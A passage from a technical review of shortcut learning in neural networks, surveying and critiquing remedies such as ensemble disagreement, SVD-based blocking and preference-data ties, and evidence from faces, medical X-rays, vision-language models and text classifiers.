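Fazla and Hashemi combine several of these ideas in a method for selecting training images. They first train a network that gives extra weight to the examples with the lowest loss, so it relies more on whatever is easiest. They then train a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its own outputs, so it gains little by learning the same factor again. An image's average loss in the first network measures how hard its shortcut factor is, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its core factor is. The method selects images with a hard shortcut factor, fills the remaining places according to the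 difficulty of the core factor, and trains an ordinary network on the selected images.

On coloured digits with a correlation of 99.5%, this raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 83.4%, using only a tenth of the training images. A random tenth gave 1.8%, so the gain depended on which images were selected. If the selection contains every exception, their share rises from one in 200 to one in 20. Ordinary training on balanced groups, which requires group labels, reached 81.5%. Fazla and Hashemi also list lower scores for Learning from Failure (77.0%), Deep Feature Reweighting (74.2%) and Just Train Twice (74.0%), but they took these from other papers, where the training setup may have differed. Their method assumes that the easy factor is the shortcut, so it should fail, as EIIL did, if the roles are swapped.

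### Making networks disagree

Ensemble disagreement is the one approach in the table designed for perfect correlations. It trains several networks on the same labelled images and adds a penalty for giving similar answers to unlabelled ones:

total loss = classification loss on labelled images + γ × agreement on unlabelled images

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. On a small blue triangle, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape give different answers, so the penalty is lower when the ensemble uses both factors. Someone then has to choose a network, for instance by testing them all on a few labelled off-diagonal examples.

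Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compare two such methods. For two networks and two classes, D-BAT measures agreement as

−log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0. If both networks are 99% sure of the same class, the penalty is 3.9. If they are 99% sure of opposite classes, it is 0.02. DivDis instead penalises the mutual information between the two networks' answers, which is zero when one network's answer reveals nothing about the other's. It also keeps the overall proportion of each answer close to a chosen value, usually the proportion in the training labels.

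The two penalties work best with different unlabelled images. In MNIST-CIFAR, if the unlabelled set reverses the training pairs, a network that uses the digit and one that uses the photograph disagree on every image. This suits D-BAT, which rewards disagreement. If all four pairs are equally common, the two networks agree half the time and their answers are independent, which suits DivDis. Benoit and colleagues found that each method did best on its matching set and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on others. The experimenter therefore needs to know roughly how the factors combine in the unlabelled data, which is itself outside information. These are also best-case results, because the researchers assumed that somebody always picks the best network. Training more than two networks brought no meaningful improvement.

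DiffDiv, the remedy for which Scimeca and colleagues trained diffusion models on diagonal data, generates the unlabelled images instead of collecting them. On coloured dSprites, it works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on the diagonal training set and stop at epoch 100, when it still produces some new combinations.
2. Generate 3,000 images, without labelling or filtering them.
3. Train 100 ResNet-18s on the diagonal training set, with a penalty for agreeing on the generated images.
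4. Measure each network's unbiased accuracy for colour, size, shape and orientation, and count it as following the factor with the highest score.

The researchers tried five penalties. Two of them, L1 and L2, reward distance from the ensemble's average answer. The other three use cross-entropy, KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) and mutual information. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with real off-diagonal images. The table shows accuracy on new diagonal images, averaged over the networks.

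| Penalty | Follow colour, generated images | Accuracy, generated images | Follow colour, real images | Accuracy, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy | 96% | 85.6% | 99% | 86.5% |
| Mutual information | 94% | 91.6% | 86% | 81.8% |
| KL divergence | 89% | 78.6% | 91% | 82.2% |
| L1 | 89% | 78.4% | 91% | 81.3% |
| L2 | 93% | 76.2% | 84% | 72.9% |

In Scimeca and colleagues' results, 89 to 96 of the 100 networks still follow colour, although they write that their method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". Most of the others follow size, the next easiest factor to learn from these images. With three of the five penalties, no network follows shape, so a user who wanted a shape classifier could not select one. The face datasets give similar results, with 77% to 98% of networks still following ethnicity on UTKFace and 91% to 100%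 following pale skin on CelebA.

The fall in accuracy is a further problem. All four factors give the same answer on a diagonal image, so a network that switches from colour to size should lose no accuracy. An average accuracy of 76% means that many networks now make errors on the original task, and some of their disagreement must come from those errors. The counting rule can hide this, because a network that is little better than chance on every factor still counts as following one of them. Scimeca and colleagues raise the average to between 86% and 98% by keeping only part of each ensemble. That average includes many networks that still follow colour, so it does not show that the others are accurate.

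The generated images are probably not the main weakness, since real off-diagonal images did little better. The size of the ensemble may be part of the problem. Even if 25 networks used each of the four factors, about a quarter of all pairs would share a factor, and the penalty would reward those pairs for differing in other ways, including mistakes. The experiment does support the narrower claim that generated images can replace real ones in this kind of training with about the same success. However, the researchers chose γ using real images without the correlation, so the method as tested still used some additional data.

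### Blocking the first solution

Yunis trains networks one after another on MNIST-CIFAR and prevents each from reusing what the earlier ones learned. The method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part detects one pattern vᵢ in the layer's input and produces the output pattern uᵢ with strength σᵢ. Yunis earlier observed that the strongest parts grow fastest in training and matter most for a network's performance, and proposes treating them as the simple features the network prefers.

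After training a four-layer network for 2,000 epochs, Yunis stores the three strongest input patterns of every layer. The next network starts from scratch, but the program removes the stored patterns from its weights and from every update:

new update = update × (I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are the stored patterns and I is the identity matrix. The network can then no longer respond to those patterns. Each round adds three more patterns per layer to the list.

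In the first round, the two strongest patterns in the first layer detected the digit and contained little signal from the photograph. Replacing the digit with one from the other class gave an error of nearly 100%, while replacing the photograph made no difference. In later rounds, the networks used finer and finer details of the digit and then began to use the photograph. Eventually, replacing the photograph gave errors above 70%, while replacing the digit hardly mattered. The networks had largely switched from the digit to the photograph because the method had destroyed most of the digit's signal.

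Two controls suggest that the details of the method matter. Treating all the weights as one long list and making the updates orthogonal to earlier solutions did not lead networks to use the photograph. Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively more emphasis to less prominent patterns, did not either. The evidence from linear probes is weaker. Their accuracy in telling cars from trucks using the middle layers rose from 65.1% in early rounds to 69.3% in late ones, but the late figure has a spread of 3.9 points.

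Yunis describes the method as needing no assumptions about the task, and it does reach a factor that ordinary training ignores. But it produces a series of solutions without indicating which is the intended one, so someone still has to decide when to stop. The replacement test that reveals the change also requires control over both halves of the image. The paper is inconsistent about error on new images, which rises over the rounds in the text but falls in a figure caption.

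The method did not carry over to a larger task. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images and tested their features on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% with the blocking method and 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks trained with blocking seem to have found the same features in a different arrangement. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' representations raised accuracy to 35.7%, but it did not help language models.

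### A procedure for judging a claimed remedy

An experimenter with a controlled dataset can test a new remedy in six steps:

1. List all the information it used beyond the training images and labels, including any off-diagonal examples or group labels used for tuning.
2. Give the same information to a simple baseline, such as ordinary training on balanced groups.
3. Test the remedy's assumption directly. If it guesses the minority, for example, report how many of the guesses are right.
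4. Measure unbiased accuracy for every factor and every network, next to the chance level and the accuracy on new diagonal images. A network that has only changed factors should still be accurate on the diagonal.
5. Swap the core and shortcut factors and repeat the test with the same settings. A remedy that works in only one direction has a fixed preference for one factor.
6. If the remedy produces several networks, choose one using only information that a real user would have, and report that network's accuracy instead of the best one's.

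## Checking whether a synthetic result holds on natural data

A result obtained with coloured shapes is more convincing if it also holds in three increasingly realistic tests. Researchers can first repeat the experiment on photographs with labelled factors. They can then alter one factor in real images and check whether networks respond as predicted. Finally, they can look for the predicted failures in models that other people trained for other purposes. Researchers have less control in each successive test, and in the last one, nobody may know exactly what the training data contained.

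### The card-sorting test on faces

Scimeca and colleagues ran their card-sorting test on UTKFace with ethnicity, gender and age as factors. All three network designs relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, gender became the dominant factor. On coloured dSprites, networks had also relied on factors in a stable order, moving to the next when the dominant one no longer predicted the label.

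However, the preference was much weaker on faces. Colour accounted for nearly all the networks' answers on the drawings, but no single factor did so on the faces. The researchers compare the preference for ethnicity with the preference for colour and conclude that networks favour skin colour. Their test does not isolate skin colour, because ethnicity labels can also correlate with hair and facial features.

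In their later work on ensembles, Scimeca and colleagues came closer to comparing colour with shape. They trained 100 ResNet-18s on CelebA faces whose "pale skin" and "oval face" labels always agreed. All 100 networks followed pale skin more than face shape. On UTKFace, all 100 followed ethnicity more than gender or age.

The CelebA result has two weaknesses. First, the networks may not have used face shape because its labels are hard to learn. Whether a face is oval is a matter of degree, and accuracy on new faces of the same kind was only 85.7%. Training networks on face shape alone would test this. Second, with two factors and two classes, every prediction for an off-diagonal face matches one factor or the other, so a network that responds to lighting would count as using pale skin if pale faces tend to appear in brighter photographs.

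### Changing availability in photographs

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. They found a similar pattern on CelebA, with "attractive" as the core factor and "smiling" as the shortcut.

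Suppose the bird is right 99% of the time and the background 90%, with independent errors. A classifier that could read both factors perfectly should then, unlike these networks, follow the bird whenever the two conflict. But these networks learned from only 1,200 photographs, and a network that recognised the bird correctly 85% of the time would be more accurate if it followed the background. The excess reliance on the background may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to learn about birds from so few images, and more data might reduce it.

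To test availability directly, the researchers trained networks on altered photographs. They enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it, or covered it with one of two kinds of noise. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird when bird and background conflicted. The effect of removing colour suggests that the networks use the colour of the water or forest as a shortcut, as well as the background's content.

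The size result matches the earlier experiment with a circle and a square. Enlarging a bird also makes its details easier to see, so it changes two things at once. Removing patches of background avoids this problem and gave the same result. Waterbirds images are composites, though, and the experimenter can alter their backgrounds cleanly only because each bird's outline is available.

### Errors of vision-language models

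Nobody can list the correlations in the huge collections of pictures and text used to train vision-language models, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o had wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers asked it which of these errors a misleading factor could explain. It proposed 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of them. In a typical case, a model says the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in the sunshine.

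For each case, they generated ten images with the suspected factor and ten without it, keeping the question and the right answer the same. They kept a case if the factor lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 cases, on which they tested 15 models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the misleading factor | Ordinary questions |
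|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The scores on the original images exaggerate the problem, because the researchers selected these questions because GPT-4o had answered them incorrectly. The comparison of generated images is better evidence, but the selection rule is lenient. A model that was right half the time with or without the factor would show a gap of at least 30 points in about 13% of cases by chance, and each case had three models that could show such a gap. The benchmark shows that these failures occur in models trained elsewhere, but not how common they are. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

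In 37% of the cases, the most conspicuous object in the scene had apparently misled the model. This fits the synthetic results on object size. Another 33% involved objects that usually occur together.

Warning the models about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning helped more, raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations it had not seen in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, but its overall performance fell by 14%. The model may instead have learned a new shortcut. The conspicuous answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning images, so a model could do well by avoiding it, but would then make mistakes on ordinary questions where the conspicuous answer is right.

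### Patterns that text classifiers use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcut factors in text. It studies two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites sentences to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the method measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In an audit of 100 rewrites, 94 preserved the right answer.

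The search found ten patterns, including high word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of a contradiction in the training data were ten times as high when this pattern was present. As the synthetic experiments on availability would suggest, a strong correlation in natural data is not enough to predict which shortcut a model learns.

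On film reviews, the method found many words that correlated with the sentiment, but removing them barely changed the classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a successful control, since sentiment words are relevant to the task. The control is weak, because a rewrite that must preserve the sentiment will usually replace one positive expression with another.

### Shortcuts in medical images

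In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024), networks learned to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to an NYU summary, the researchers analysed thousands of X-rays and the predictions were highly accurate. Hill and colleagues present the result as a warning that a network can easily produce accurate predictions with no plausible medical basis.

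According to Dartmouth Health, where the research took place, the networks used differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Removing such cues helped only a little because the networks learned other patterns instead. Similarly, in the card-sorting test, networks rely on another factor once their preferred one stops predicting the label. Some of the patterns may also come from the patients. *RoentMod*, which introduces a generative model for editing chest X-rays, notes that networks can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from medical images. If beer drinking varies with these traits, a network can use them to predict it without detecting any sign of beer in the X-ray.

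A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass the usual check, which is a test on out-of-distribution data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that most of its models' performance came from shortcuts, and warned that a test at another hospital may not reveal them if the same shortcuts are correlated with the diagnosis there too.

### Learning from human preferences

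Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. A model can pick up shortcuts from these labels, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study this with a simple model that separates core from shortcut features. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model to give preferred responses a higher implicit reward. In their model, the reward difference between two responses is

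m = β(θ_c · Δ_c + θ_s · Δ_s),

where Δ_c and Δ_s are the differences in core and shortcut features, θ_c and θ_s are the weights that training has added to them, and β is a constant. The loss is cross-entropy, with m as the margin.

The model can learn a shortcut in two ways. The preferred responses may have more of the shortcut feature on average, for example by being longer, or the feature may vary with the core features, as when better answers tend to be longer. Moya and colleagues point out that collecting more data from the same source does not remove either relationship. However, unlimited data would drive the shortcut weight to zero if people's choices depended only on the core features, in exactly the way the model assumes. The problem persists when the shortcut adds information about the labels or the model fits people's choices imperfectly.

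Their remedy adds *ties*, pairs of responses with the same core features but different shortcut features. Either response is equally likely to carry the label "preferred", so the shortcut cannot predict it. The gradient from a tie is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) Δ_s.

If the model gives both responses the same reward, m is 0 and the tie has no effect. At a reward difference of 4, the gradient is almost ten times as large as at 0.2. The researchers therefore propose training on the ties with the largest reward differences, which they can find by running the model without calculating gradients. They prove that, to a first approximation, this is the best choice on average if the shortcut differences follow a particular Gaussian distribution.

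The experiments move from toy data towards language. Each one reverses the shortcut's correlation in the test:

- In the simple model, with ten core and ten shortcut features, 100 selected ties worked as well as about 300 random ones.
- In a neural network that received a scrambled mixture of these features, 500 selected ties gave about 7.5 percentage points more accuracy than 500 random ones.
- Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, chose between hotels whose value depended on price, distance and star rating, while seven other fields served as shortcuts. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1% for selected ties and 74.6% for random ones.
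- The same model learned to prefer safe responses from a public dataset, to which the researchers had added emojis as a shortcut. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

The advantage of selecting ties carried over to a real language model, even though the theory covers only the simple model. The shortcuts were still artificial. Deleting emojis is an easy way to make a tie, but making one for length requires a shorter answer that is exactly as good. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

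Ravuru and Srivastava applied their search to natural comparisons in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and found that length and formatting often correlated with the label. They did not test whether a model used these patterns, and some may not be shortcuts. For example, apologetic refusals strongly predicted the label for safety prompts, where refusing is often the right response.

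### Objections to generalising from synthetic data

In natural data, an experimenter cannot always change one factor alone. Making a face look older, for example, also changes its skin and hair. Scimeca and colleagues reply that their test does not require independent factors, only labelled examples of every combination. Those examples are enough to measure which labels a network's answers match, but not to identify which image features the network uses. Hiding part of the image does not fully solve this problem. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks trained on medical images, points out that a network can use the right region of an eye photograph but the wrong feature within it.

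Some tasks outside vision allow an exact test for shortcuts, because the task itself determines which information is irrelevant. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical function. Both algorithms only compare values to see which is smaller, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't change which algorithm does better. Yet the predictions' R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23 on stretched functions. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change had an R² of 0.45 with or without stretching. The functions in this experiment are artificial.

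Pretraining can change which factors are available, so a ranking from networks trained from scratch may not apply to pretrained ones. Hermann and colleagues repeated their background changes with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, training only its last layer. Pretraining helped, but the changes still affected how much the network relied on the bird. In text, RoBERTa, which had stronger pretraining than BERT, did not rely on three contradiction patterns that BERT used. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT after ordinary training. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical models, adds that one pretrained model can pass its shortcuts on to many later tasks. Pretrained networks therefore still need to be tested for shortcuts.

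Perfect correlations are rare in natural data, and a few exceptions can change what a network learns. Results from diagonal training sets are therefore best read as showing which factor a network prefers when all of them predict the label equally well, not how strongly a deployed model will rely on that factor. Experiments with partial correlations, such as those on Waterbirds, partly address this limitation. Some real datasets also come close to perfect correlation. The COVID-19 study describes "near worst-case confounding" in training sets that took their positive and negative X-rays from separate sources, so that every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

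Finally, the experimenter chooses which factors to test, and a network may use one that nobody thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* and *UNMASK* reduce this problem by starting from a model's errors or from automatically generated patterns, but both depend on what a language model can propose. *UNMASK* considers only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, which excludes most differences of style or topic. On CivilComments, it recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled, without using their labels, but missed "male" and "female". It also often removes several patterns from a text at once, so the measured effect can overstate how much a classifier depends on any one of them.
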